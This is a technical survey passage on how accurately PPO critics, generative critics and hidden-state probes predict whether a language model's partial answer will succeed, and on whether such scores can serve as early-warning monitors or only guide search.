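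A single attempt was right 19.4% of the time, and an ordinary majority vote reached 39.7%. Weighting the votes by value raised this to 43.2%, and also using the value model to guide the search raised it to 45.7%. Judging unfinished text therefore accounted for 2.5 points of the 6-point improvement over majority voting, or about three problems out of 120. The reported uncertainty on each figure is 1 to 1.4 points. A separate test gives further evidence that judging unfinished text helps, because a search that chose blocks at random but still weighted the final votes did worse than the guided search at every budget.

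Wang and colleagues also tested block lengths from 16 to 16,384 tokens and found that accuracy declined with blocks shorter than 4,096. Two short continuations of the same text probably differ too little in value for the model to rank them correctly. Guided solutions were 12% shorter on average, perhaps because the model had learned to detect reasoning that would run out of space.

The same value model helped larger policies less. It raised accuracy from 50.5% to 56.4% for a 7-billion-parameter policy, but only from 59.6% to 61.0% for a 14-billion-parameter one. On one competition, the larger policy did better with plain voting than with the value model.

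*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) improved guided search by estimating how uncertain a PRM's scores are. Across 15 pairings of policies and PRMs, its average accuracy on a hard mathematics competition was 17.4%, compared with 13.6% for the best earlier method. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a pretrained critic's forecasts as the reward for further training. The resulting policy matched one trained by PPO on real outcomes when the forecasts were converted to 0 or 1. This is another sign that a critic can hold useful information about how an answer will end.

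*Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) is often relevant to developers without a critic, but its method trains the policy to verify finished solutions, so the gains provide little evidence about unfinished ones.

Tree search is hard to use with agents because software often can't return a computer to an earlier state. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring actions before any are carried out. The policy proposes four actions, a critic estimates the chance of eventual success after each, and the agent carries out only the one with the highest estimate. On 50 software repair tasks, this raised the success rate from 22.8% to 32.4%, averaged over ten repetitions. With GPT-4o as the policy, the rate rose from 22.0% to 29.2%,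 even though the critic had not been trained on any of that model's runs.

On average, the critic scored successful runs higher than failed ones from the start, and the gap widened as the runs progressed. This is encouraging for using the critic as a monitor, but the scores of many individual successful and failed runs may still overlap, and the search also inflated the scores of runs that later failed.

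### Choosing a candidate and raising an alarm

A search uses the critic's scores to compare candidates for the same prompt, usually at similar lengths, whereas an alarm compares a single run's score with a threshold that also applies to other prompts.

| Prompt | Candidate | True chance of success | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Easy | B | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Hard | C | 0.30 | 0.80 |
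| Hard | D | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The scores are 0.5 too low on the easy prompt and 0.5 too high on the hard one. A search still chooses the better candidate for each prompt, A and C. An alarm that sounds below 0.5 would stop A and B, which will probably succeed, and let C and D continue. PPO critics are prone to this error because their scores depend on the drift penalty and the number of tokens left. Those effects partly cancel when a search compares similar candidates, but they remain when an operator looks at one run.

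*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing among actions does at least as well as the original policy if the chosen actions have an average advantage of zero or more over the states the agent visits. The choices can be wrong in many of those states as long as the good ones outweigh them. In the paper's experiments, a second language model reads a list of four or eight possible actions and picks the best one. This improved success on computer terminal tasks by 5–10%, but it doesn't produce a score that an operator could compare with a threshold. The second model was also more capable than the first, which may explain part of the gain.

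Some searches do use a threshold. *LiteSearch* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) used a value network to guide solutions to school maths problems. The network's Brier score, the average squared difference between its predictions and the outcomes, improved only from 0.21 at the early steps to 0.14 at the late ones. If 60% of answers are right, predicting 0.6 every time would score 0.24, so the early predictions were not much better than a constant guess.

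Even so, abandoning partial solutions that scored below 0.5 and trying another branch raised one policy's accuracy from 61% to 72%. Keeping the five highest-scoring partial solutions at each step instead raised it to 80%, but used ten times as many tokens as the threshold method. A threshold on an imprecise score can therefore be useful when a wrong rejection only means trying again, but a monitor that stops the only run may lose a good answer. InferenceGuard can also tolerate some wrong rejections at its cutoff of 0.5, because its search has many other candidates.

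A critic that steers poorly may still be a good monitor. If a critic had learned only how difficult each prompt was, it would give every continuation of a prompt the same score. It would be useless for search, but it could still warn that a run was likely to fail. Real critics can also be weak at local comparisons. In *TPPO* (2026), standard critics correctly predicted whether the value would rise or fall over a short stretch of text only about 51% of the time.

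## How accurately does a critic judge an unfinished answer?

The most direct way to test a critic is to compare its score for an unfinished answer with the share of rollouts from that point that succeed. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on critics trained alongside maths models. The critics scored well on the usual measure of fit but did poorly on almost everything a monitor would need.

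### A critic checked against 256 rollouts

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained the largest model in their study, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath, with PPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They first searched widely for good PPO settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results. They then ran 256 rollouts from each step of the model's solutions and took the success rate as the true value. The standard error of this estimate is at most √(0.25/256), or about 0.03.

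The measure of fit was explained variance, this time computed against true values instead of training targets. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the overall average scores 0. The PPO critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks, which would normally mean that training had gone well.

The 7-billion-parameter model's critic did worse on a stricter measure, the share of scores within 0.05 of the true value. This share began low and reached about 65% by the end of training, while averaging just nine rollouts gave 70–90% throughout. Nine rollouts can only produce multiples of 1/9, none of which lies within 0.05 of 0.5, so most steps probably had true values close to 0 or 1. At the end of training, the critic was therefore still off by more than 0.05 on about a third of the steps, even though many of them probably had nearly certain outcomes. It often gave high scores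 to solutions almost certain to fail and low scores to ones almost certain to succeed.

The critic also had to pick the best of five possible next steps from the same point. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the critic stayed near that rate for most of training. This test is hard because most steps hardly change the chance of success, so the five options must often have been nearly equal. But comparing the options by running nine rollouts from each identified the best step with high accuracy, so they usually differed enough to tell apart.

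### Good fit without telling attempts apart

A critic can achieve high explained variance by learning which prompts are hard. Suppose that, for each of two prompts, half the attempted answers are sound at the midpoint and half contain a flaw. The critic's prediction depends only on the prompt.

| Prompt | Attempt so far | True value | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Sound | 0.95 | 0.80 |
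| Easy | Flawed | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Hard | Sound | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Hard | Flawed | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Every score is off by 0.15, so the squared errors add up to 0.09. The true values have a mean of 0.50, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.45. The explained variance is 1 − 0.09/0.45 = 0.80, in the middle of the range that Kazemnejad and colleagues found. Yet the critic does not distinguish a sound attempt from a flawed one at either prompt. A critic that scored the flawed attempt above the sound one at both prompts, giving the four rows 0.77, 0.83, 0.17 and 0.23, would still explain 71% of the variance.

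AUROC has the same weakness when it pools different prompts. With equal numbers of attempts in each row, the critic in the table scores 0.80, not far below the 0.875 that the true values would score. Within a single prompt, the critic scores 0.50, no better than guessing, while the true values would score 0.73.

The results from MATH fit this explanation but don't prove it. Choosing among five next steps is harder than comparing two attempts that diverged hundreds of tokens earlier, so a critic could fail at the first task and still succeed at the second. To find out, an operator could compute the AUROC separately for each prompt, or compare the critic with a predictor that uses only the prompt. If the critic does no better than the prompt-only predictor, a model that needs less compute could give the same warning before the first token. Probes on hidden states need the same check.

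### Accuracy along the answer

In the tests on MATH, the critic's average error grew as more of the solution appeared, while the error of the nine-rollout estimate shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memory, whereas later steps are more varied. PPO also broke down when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.0, which made the solutions even more varied. *TPPO* also reports errors that grow towards the end of answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

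Another possible reason for the growth, unrelated to memory, is that the true values move towards 0 and 1 as the answer is written and the critic's estimates don't follow them. In the pen problem, the value at the prompt is 0.64, so a critic that gives 0.64 at every position has no error at the start. After the first step it is 0.26 too low on 60% of runs and 0.39 too high on the rest, an average error of 0.31. Once the answer is complete, the average error is 0.46, even though the critic has not become worse at reading text.

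This also explains why the value network in *LiteSearch* seemed to get better as the solution progressed. Its Brier score compared predictions with final outcomes, which depend partly on luck that no early prediction could account for. The constant critic's Brier score would be 0.23 at every position, so any use a critic made of the text would show up as an improvement. A critic can therefore get better at predicting outcomes while falling further behind a perfect critic. A monitor's late alarms may be more reliable than its early ones and still miss many answers that have visibly gone wrong.

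### What goes wrong over thousands of tokens

The solutions in these tests had at most 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models write far longer answers, and two training methods from 2025, VC-PPO (Yuan and colleagues) and VAPO (Yue and colleagues), are meant to correct the problems critics have with answers of that length.

A critic may judge unfinished answers poorly early in training because of how it is initialized. Developers often start with a copy of the reward model or the initial policy and give it an output layer for values. A reward model's scores for unfinished answers may be badly biased, and a new output layer has not yet been trained to predict values. If PPO starts immediately, the policy learns from these early estimates before the critic has corrected them. When λ is below 1, the critic's own training targets also include them.

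The other problem is that, at λ = 0.95, the real outcome has almost no weight in the early targets of a long answer.

According to *Bringing Value Models Back*, VC-PPO addresses the starting bias by pretraining the critic before reinforcement learning, and the fading signal by setting the critic's λ to 1. VAPO also addresses value bias, as well as widely varying answer lengths and rare rewards. In the version tested in *TPPO*, the λ used for the policy's advantages varies with answer length, and an extra loss term raises the probability of correct answers. These two changes help the policy make better use of its rewards, but they don't directly make the critic more accurate.

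An operator who trains a value model on saved outputs from a fixed policy can apply both of VC-PPO's repairs with little extra effort, because the policy doesn't change and the final outcome can be the target for every prefix. But the repairs don't seem to be enough. *Bringing Value Models Back* adopted them and still found value learning inadequate. The ordinary PPO critic in *TPPO* also learned with λ = 1, and its scores barely reflected whether an answer was getting better or worse. In the same paper, VAPO's policy did no better overall than PPO's, averaging 32.0% against 34.6% on seven maths benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 37.6% against 37.5% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

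### Competing explanations and repairs

Several 2026 papers try to restore critics but disagree about what is wrong with them. *Bringing Value Models Back* argues that an ordinary critic cannot do enough computation in one pass. The paper trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the outcomes of a frozen 8-billion-parameter policy, then compared their scores with averages over rollouts. Larger critics were not reliably better. Results also varied sharply across ten runs at each size that differed only in random seed.

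Part of the argument comes from complexity theory. For some constructed decision problems, computing the value is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only a class of problems that most theorists believe is smaller. Letting the model write out intermediate steps removes this limit. But this result concerns exact values in the worst case, so it does not show that ordinary maths answers are that hard to judge, or that a monitor needs more than a rough estimate. The failure of larger critics to improve is more relevant evidence.

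The proposed fix is GenAC, a generative critic. This language model reasons in words about the problem's difficulty, the policy's ability and any errors so far, then gives a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate. GenAC had lower error than an ordinary critic, improved more with size and varied less between repetitions. GPT-5, a far stronger model, estimated value poorly without enough information about the policy, which makes sense if a value depends on which model will finish the answer.

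*TPPO* attributes the critic's poor tracking of changes in value to scoring every prefix separately. The paper took eight answers to each of 64 training prompts, ran 128 rollouts from each of nine points in every answer, and checked whether the critic's score moved in the same direction as the true value between neighbouring points. Agreement was 50.3% at the first checkpoint and had fallen to 45.9% by the last. In one answer, the false claim that "the only solution is x=0" lowered the chance of success by 0.99, while the critic's score rose by 0.04. An alarm based on falling value would be meant to catch such errors. Many of the true changes were small enough to be partly noise, but noise doesn't fully explain the low agreement. In a separate comparison with a fixed policy, which produced the figure of about 51% given earlier, agreement hardly improved when only changes larger than one standard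 error were counted.

The repair uses a form of Bayes' rule. The log-odds of a chance V are ln(V / (1 − V)), and each new token changes them by

ln(probability of the token among runs that succeed / its probability among runs that fail)

In the pen problem, "six packs" appears in 10 of the 64 successful runs and 30 of the 36 failures. The ratio of these rates is 0.156/0.833, or 0.19, and its logarithm is −1.67. Adding that to the log-odds at the prompt, 0.58, gives −1.10, which converts to a value of 0.25. *TPPO* builds this addition into the critic. The network outputs one number per token, and the score is the running total, converted to a probability.

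With the policy held fixed, this raised agreement on direction from 50.7% to 52.7%, or from 51.1% to 53.9% on the larger changes. When each critic trained alongside its own policy, the advantage over PPO grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 percentage points at the later checkpoints. The new critic's error on AIME answers was also lower at every position. The policy improved much more, with the 8-billion-parameter model's average on the maths benchmarks rising from 37.5% to 45.9%. A critic can therefore help training a great deal and still be very weak at detecting where an answer goes wrong, so a better-trained policy is poor evidence that its critic would make a good monitor.

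*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a method that requires less from the critic. Its 4-billion-parameter policy writes olympiad proofs of up to 50,000 tokens and also acts as the critic. The software pauses a proof and prompts the model to predict what share of the marks the proof will earn, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The method relies on these predictions only for problems where the critic has already been accurate, and it compares continuations of 10,000 tokens so that they are long enough to have diverged.

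At one checkpoint, Wen and colleagues cut off proofs of 256 such problems at random points and ran 16 full continuations from each. The critic's score at the cut was off by 0.211 on average. Averaging over the 16 continuations after another 10,000 tokens reduced the error to 0.065, but much of that drop came from real marks replacing the critic's scores. In 91 of the 256 groups, every continuation had received its real mark by then, so the error was zero by construction. In the 67 groups where the critic supplied all 16 scores, the error was 0.106. Averaging 16 scores also cancels mistakes that would remain if a monitor watched only one answer, so 0.211 is the better guide to the error of a single check.

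This study also provides some evidence that a critic can tell apart attempts at the same problem. Within groups, continuations' scores relative to the group average had a correlation of 0.39 with their real marks relative to the group average. Even a perfect critic would not reach 1, because the mark of one run is partly luck. However, for about 30% of the continuations, the study used the real mark in place of a score, which raises the correlation.

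The selection of these problems also favoured the critic. A problem qualified only if the critic's recorded error on it was below 0.18 and, for most of training, only if the policy had solved it at least once. The critic could then read that solution as a reference, which lowered its error at all four checkpoints tested. Training stalled when Wen and colleagues dropped the check on individual problems, at a stage when only 18% of problems would have passed it. An operator has no graded attempts at a new prompt, and so cannot know whether the critic is reliable on it.

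Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026), in *Let Credit Follow Computation*, attribute critics' poor predictions to a mismatch between the critic's internal representation and the targets it must predict. Their redesigned critic pools hidden states from the policy's upper layers, guided by the policy's attention pattern, which records how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In their experiments, ordinary critics had explained variances of −0.15 and −0.08, worse than guessing a constant, while the redesigned critics reached 0.45 and 0.52.

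Those figures measure fit to the training targets, and the targets are unusual. At each token, the method keeps an average of only 61% of the value that comes later. If the share were exactly 61% every time, a reward ten tokens away would count for 0.7% of its size. Even a perfect critic for these targets would give a score near zero through most of an answer, whether or not the answer was going to succeed. The result is therefore of little use for judging early warning. The redesign changed several parts of the critic at once, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the hidden states, and Shi and colleagues say that their experiments do not show that every ordinary critic must fail. An operator could still train a critic with this design on final outcomes.

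### The cost of running each one

Running a critic takes less memory than training one. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that training a 7-billion-parameter critic takes 112 GB, most of which holds data used only for updating the network. The weights alone take about 14 GB at two bytes each. The critic must still process every token the policy generates, so a critic as large as the policy adds roughly as much computation as the policy itself. It can, however, process tokens in batches instead of one at a time.

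| Monitor | Extra work per check | Extra model to store | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO critic | One pass over the new tokens | Usually about the size of the policy | Scores may need rescaling |
| *TPPO* | The same | The same | Must include every token in the running total |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Writing out a chain of reasoning | A second language model | Eleven possible scores |
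| Wen and colleagues | A short question and at most four tokens of answer | None | The policy must have learned to score itself |
| Shi and colleagues | A small network on states already computed | Under 0.5% of the policy's size | Needs hidden states and attention |
| Nine rollouts | Nine continuations to the end | None | Far slower than a critic |

How much computation the generative critic adds depends on how often it runs. If it wrote 500 tokens of reasoning per check, ten checks on a 10,000-token answer would add 5,000 tokens. The self-scoring policy would add much less computation, because the software can reuse its work on the prefix and add only the question. Shi and colleagues' critic should add the least, but they have no measurements of speed or memory to confirm this.

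Rollouts are the accurate alternative in most of these studies, but they take many more tokens. Checking a 1,000-token answer once at its halfway point with nine continuations takes about 4,500 tokens, the length of four and a half complete answers. That might be acceptable before an agent does something irreversible, but hardly for routine checks.

### A critic for text that takes shape all at once

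Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained critics for flow language models in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*. A flow language model starts with random noise at every position of the answer and refines all the positions together, usually over 64 steps in these experiments. It turns the result into tokens only at the end. The critic reads the partly refined answer and predicts whether it will pass an automatic check.

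On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, the critic's AUROC was only about 0.6 at the steps tested up to step 24. Prediction is much easier at later steps, because by then the state contains nearly everything that determines the answer. Han and colleagues tested the critic regularly during training, at step 40 on most of the puzzles, and gave it extra updates whenever its AUROC fell below 0.9. On Game24, a similar puzzle, the best critic's scores correlated with the outcomes at 0.93. Choosing its top-ranked candidate gave a correct answer 94% of the time, compared with 55% for a random choice.

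The critic's weak start was partly due to the 64-step procedure. That procedure adds a lot of fresh noise along the way, and its early states on Countdown held almost no information about the outcome. Han and colleagues instead pretrained that critic on states from a 16-step procedure, which takes less compute. More random sampling can also keep the outcome undecided for longer in an ordinary language model.

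The high accuracy late in the process is less likely to carry over to models that write token by token. Two thirds of the way through, a flow model has a rough version of the whole answer, including its last line, so judging it is close to checking a finished solution. A token-by-token model has not yet written the final third, which is often where the answer to a maths problem appears. A flow model also runs for a fixed number of steps, so the amount of refinement left is always known, whereas an ordinary critic has to estimate how long the answer will be. The experiments covered one model with 105 million parameters and four puzzles whose answers can be checked exactly.

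The flow critics also needed constant retraining. When Han and colleagues stopped updating one while the policy kept learning from it, its predicted chance of success rose to nearly 100%, but the real success rate fell to nearly zero.

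## Do a model's hidden states already contain a value estimate?

A policy trained without a critic may still hold information about how its answers will turn out. To choose each token, it computes a hidden state at every layer. Some of the information in those states, such as how familiar a problem looks or whether two results disagree, also helps predict whether the answer will succeed. If a small probe can predict the outcome from these states, an operator doesn't need a second large model to do it.

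### Why a policy might represent its own value

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, start from a known result in reinforcement learning. If a policy earns reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, the best possible policy satisfies

ln π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a | s) is the probability of token a after prefix s, V(s) is the value of the prefix, Q(s, a) is the value after a is added, and τ sets the size of the bonus. An ideal policy's probabilities therefore depend on values, so a capable model might compute something like a value while choosing a token. The paper offers this as motivation, not proof.

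However, the policy in this formula depends only on differences between values. If τ is 0.1 and the two possible next tokens lead to values of 0.9 and 0.7, the ideal policy picks the better token 88% of the time. It does the same if the values are 0.3 and 0.1. A policy can therefore choose well without representing whether its position is promising or hopeless, which is the most important information for a monitor.

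Experiments can test whether real models represent a value estimate. Researchers usually run the model on many prompts, save its hidden states, record which answers were right, and train a probe to predict the outcome on questions it has not seen. With different labels, they can train probes to detect unsafe text or decide when to abstain. A successful probe shows that an outside observer can extract the information, but not that the model uses it.

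### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network, or probe, on the hidden states of one layer at a time, using temporal-difference targets with almost no discounting. A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, or coordinates, which the paper calls neurons. To test how many the probe needed, the researchers removed coordinates step by step, starting with those on which the probe's weights were smallest. The probe's AUROC hardly changed even when it read only 1% of the coordinates. The researchers call these remaining coordinates value neurons.

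This result concerns how few coordinates suffice, and the forecasts were only modestly accurate. The main tests used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The average AUROC across four models and two benchmarks was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, question length predicted better than the probe on both benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.71 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The probe's figures also came from whichever amount of pruning worked best, which favored the probe. At the last token of a finished response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8, but the probe then had access to the whole solution.

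The paper's case for temporal-difference training is that a probe fitted directly to outcomes can rely on fixed features of the question. The concern is reasonable, but a test at the end of the prompt can't settle it, because only the question is available at that point.

The probe selected many of the same coordinates in an ordinary Qwen model and in two versions that other teams had trained further by reinforcement learning. When the probe kept 1% of coordinates, the base model's set overlapped with each trained model's set by about 0.28, measured as the number of coordinates in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets of the same size would overlap by 0.005. Whatever the probe detects was therefore largely present before reinforcement learning.

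The researchers trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of a solution changes the value, which they estimated from rollouts at every paragraph boundary. They call the coordinates this probe relies on "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. In their examples, coordinate 1517 of layer 5 spikes when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes an error.

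A signal like that would suit an alarm for falling value, but the test was easier than live monitoring in two ways. The probe was trained and tested only on paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, which a monitor could not identify in advance. Even with this filter, the average rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes was only 0.28 across the layers of one model, and it fell to 0.15 with a threshold of 0.1. The method also rescales each coordinate by its mean and spread over the entire response, which a monitor could not compute before the response ends. Still, a search that used the probe to pick the best of four candidates at each paragraph boundary reached an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 over three models, compared with 66.1% for picking at random.

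### What happens when the coordinates are switched off

Xu and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model relies on its value neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer and measuring the model's accuracy on MATH500. The intact model scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons set to zero | Random coordinates | Coordinates from a next-token probe | Coordinates chosen by Wanda |
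|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Wanda is a pruning method that selects parts of a network by the size of their weights and activations. The next-token probe had the same design as the value probe but was trained on an objective unrelated to reward. Removing the parts selected by either method did much less damage than removing the value neurons. Removing the layer 2 value neurons also cut accuracy on grade-school maths from 93.0% to 52.8%, while scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points, one rising and the other falling.

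The paper describes these results as preliminary. A probe trained on different rollouts might select different coordinates, and the selected ones may overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large. Some of those affect everything the network does, so removing them would wreck its reasoning even if they had nothing to do with value. The researchers tested several known types of large or influential coordinates and found much smaller drops, at most 11 points. But they ran those tests only in layer 2, and the collapse to 1.2% happened in layer 5.

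Even without this confound, the ablation would show only that the model needs these coordinates to reason. A coordinate that stored an intermediate result would also be necessary, and would also help a probe predict success. A stronger test would shift the coordinates slightly, so that the model still wrote fluently, and check whether it behaved as though its chance of success had changed, for instance by rechecking its work or starting again.

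### A probe that replaces the critic

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe on the policy's own hidden states during reinforcement learning. Their method, POISE, subtracts the probe's prediction from each reward as a baseline. The probe replaces PPO's critic and GRPO's group mean, and it adds almost no computation.

The policy writes two answers to each prompt. From each answer the probe reads the average hidden state over the last tokens of the prompt, the average over the last tokens of the reasoning, and the policy's average uncertainty about its next token. It learns to predict the reward of the other answer. The baseline is crossed in the same way:

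advantage of answer 1 = reward of answer 1 − prediction from answer 2

advantage of answer 2 = reward of answer 2 − prediction from answer 1

Suppose answer 1 is right and answer 2 is wrong, and the probe predicts 0.6 from answer 1 and 0.7 from answer 2. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the prediction from the other answer, so answer 1 gets 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and answer 2 gets 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Subtracting the prediction from the same answer would bias the policy's updates. When Choi and colleagues tried this, the average score on seven maths benchmarks was 40.7%, compared with 50.1% when they used the other answer's prediction.

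PPO with a full-size critic scored 49.3% in the same test, so the probe did at least as well as the critic it replaced. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on six kinds of task averaged 58.1% across 17 benchmarks with POISE and 56.8% with a strong variant of GRPO. Every 40 steps, the researchers compared the probe's predictions with averages over eight rollouts. The probe learned from recent answers at every step, and its accuracy held steady as the policy improved.

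Of the methods here, POISE comes closest to a critic built into the policy, but it doesn't estimate value token by token. Its probe must predict the reward of a separate answer, so it learns the value of the prompt and deliberately excludes the chance that this particular answer will succeed. Choi and colleagues leave values for individual tokens to future work. The probe also reads the end of the reasoning, which is too late for much of an early warning. In a direct test of prediction, the probe often beat a trained critic, but the critic read only the prompt, while the probe also had a finished attempt. A version of POISE that read only the prompt scored 47.5%, so much of the useful information seems to be available before the policy starts to write.

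### How early a probe can predict success

Several studies have trained probes to predict how a particular answer will turn out, at points ranging from the end of the prompt to just before the answer appears. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, uses the hidden state at the last token of a programming task to predict whether the model's first attempt will pass its tests. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, applies the probe after a few tokens of reasoning. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply it at the end of the first step. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, uses the first 48 tokens of an answer and includes only answers that have not stated a conclusion by then.

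| Study | Point of reading | Model and task | Probe's AUROC | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Cicco | End of prompt | Qwen3-4B, 444 coding tasks | 0.881 | 0.657 from prompt length |
| David | After 4 tokens | Qwen3-8B, 1,500 maths problems | 0.84 | 0.59 from uncertainty and length |
| Yuan and colleagues | After first step | Qwen2.5-3B, 89 maths solutions | 0.787 | 0.590 from the words used |
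| Kirin | After 48 tokens | Ouro-RLTT, 412 answers to logic puzzles | 0.758 | 0.515 from token confidence |

The scores are lower for later readings, but they come from different models and tasks, so they don't establish a trend. Yuan and colleagues' figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.634 to 0.840.

Reasoning models often reach several provisional answers before settling on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided the reasoning into segments that each end in a provisional answer, and trained a probe to predict from earlier paragraphs whether that answer would be right. With an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a segment. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower at the middle and 5 points lower at the 95% mark. Most of the improvement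 came at the very beginning and the very end.

The choice of training problems affects whether an operator can use the scores as probabilities. A probe trained on the MATH collection ranked answers to harder AIME problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but it was poorly calibrated on them, with an average error of 0.28, compared with 0.03 on MATH itself.

Longer reasoning may make the earliest forecasts less accurate. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from before generation, and they predicted success better than the question's words or length did. But for GPT-OSS, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, the predictions became steadily less accurate as the effort increased. This fits the argument in *DeepSeek-R1* that a model that often revises its work is harder to judge from a partial answer. The probes also predicted how hard a question is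 for people more accurately than they predicted the model's own success. Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model became less alike as the model reasoned for longer.

### Is the probe only reading the question's difficulty?

A probe that reads the end of the prompt can't distinguish one attempt from another, because the hidden state there is the same however the answer turns out. Its best possible forecast is the value of the prompt, so Di Cicco's score of 0.881 measures how well the probe identifies tasks that are hard for this model. That could help an operator decide which tasks to send to a stronger model.

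Like a critic, a probe that reads part of an answer may score well just by recognising hard questions. In David's data, half the problems were easy and the model solved 85.1% of them, while the other half were hard and it solved 32.1%. A predictor given only the half each problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the probe. The probe also scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it detected more than which half a problem came from. But each half still mixed problems of different difficulty, so these scores may also partly reflect difficulty.

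The length limit may have helped this probe as well. David stopped every output at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 runs were still reasoning at that point. The model's accuracy implies about 621 failures, so most failures were probably answers cut off by the limit. A probe that recognised problems needing long solutions would score well on this test without detecting any mistakes. Kirin found the same problem in an early test on grade-school maths, where only 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a 224-token limit. With a 448-token limit, 94.2% of the answers that could be read were correct.

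Comparing two answers to the same question removes the effect of differences in difficulty between questions. Kirin did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. After the first set of puzzles gave the score of 0.758, Kirin generated 1,164 harder ones and planned most of the analysis in advance. The simple alternative now used the model's confidence in its tokens and six facts about the puzzle, including its length, the depth of proof it required and which option was correct.

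| What the predictor reads | AUROC across questions | Same-question pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence and facts about the question | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, the hidden states did no better than the simple predictor. Adding them to the simple predictor raised the AUROC by 0.053 (interval −0.006 to 0.109), so the gain might be zero. This comparison is somewhat harsh on the probe because the simple predictor uses the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question. Within questions, the simple predictor was close to guessing, while the probe scored the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74% of pairs (interval 64% to 83%). That result rests on only 73 pairs, but the share was still 71% when Kirin scored all 237 available pairs.

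This is the best evidence here that a probe can assess an individual attempt, not just the question, but it is fragile. In 78% of the pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest, so it may detect early conclusions more than errors. It ranked 53% of pairs correctly on grade-school maths and 57% on another version of the same model. Neither result clearly differs from chance.

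Yuan and colleagues also compared solutions to the same problem. On 18 problems with both correct and wrong solutions, the 3-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions had an average error score of 0.48 and its correct ones 0.28. In a 14-billion-parameter model the averages were 0.50 and 0.45. In a small reasoning model, correct solutions had the higher average error score, though with 14 problems this could be chance. The probe in this comparison appears to read complete solutions, so the results support the claim that hidden states distinguish good solutions from bad ones, but not that they do so after the first step.

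### Length and visible text

To control for prompt length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each coordinate of the hidden state from the number of tokens in the prompt, and subtracted the prediction. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842, so length explains little of the result. But long prompts are only one sign of a hard programming task, and the analysis didn't control for difficulty, although the tasks were labeled easy, medium or hard.

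It is harder to tell whether hidden states contain useful information that isn't in the text the model has already written. If they don't, a small model that reads the text could make the same predictions without access to the policy's internals. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on the words of the first step, and its AUROC was 0.197 below the probe's. They conclude that the model conceals what it detects. But their classifier used only word frequencies, and a different text classifier might have done better.

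On Kirin's first set of puzzles, the probe's advantage depended on which text classifier it was compared with. A word-frequency classifier scored 0.641, well below the probe's 0.758, but DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens, scored 0.770. Another fine-tuned model scored only 0.552, and DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin changed how the answers were labelled. On the second set, even the word-frequency classifier ranked same-question pairs as well as the probe did. A gap between a probe and a single text classifier is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

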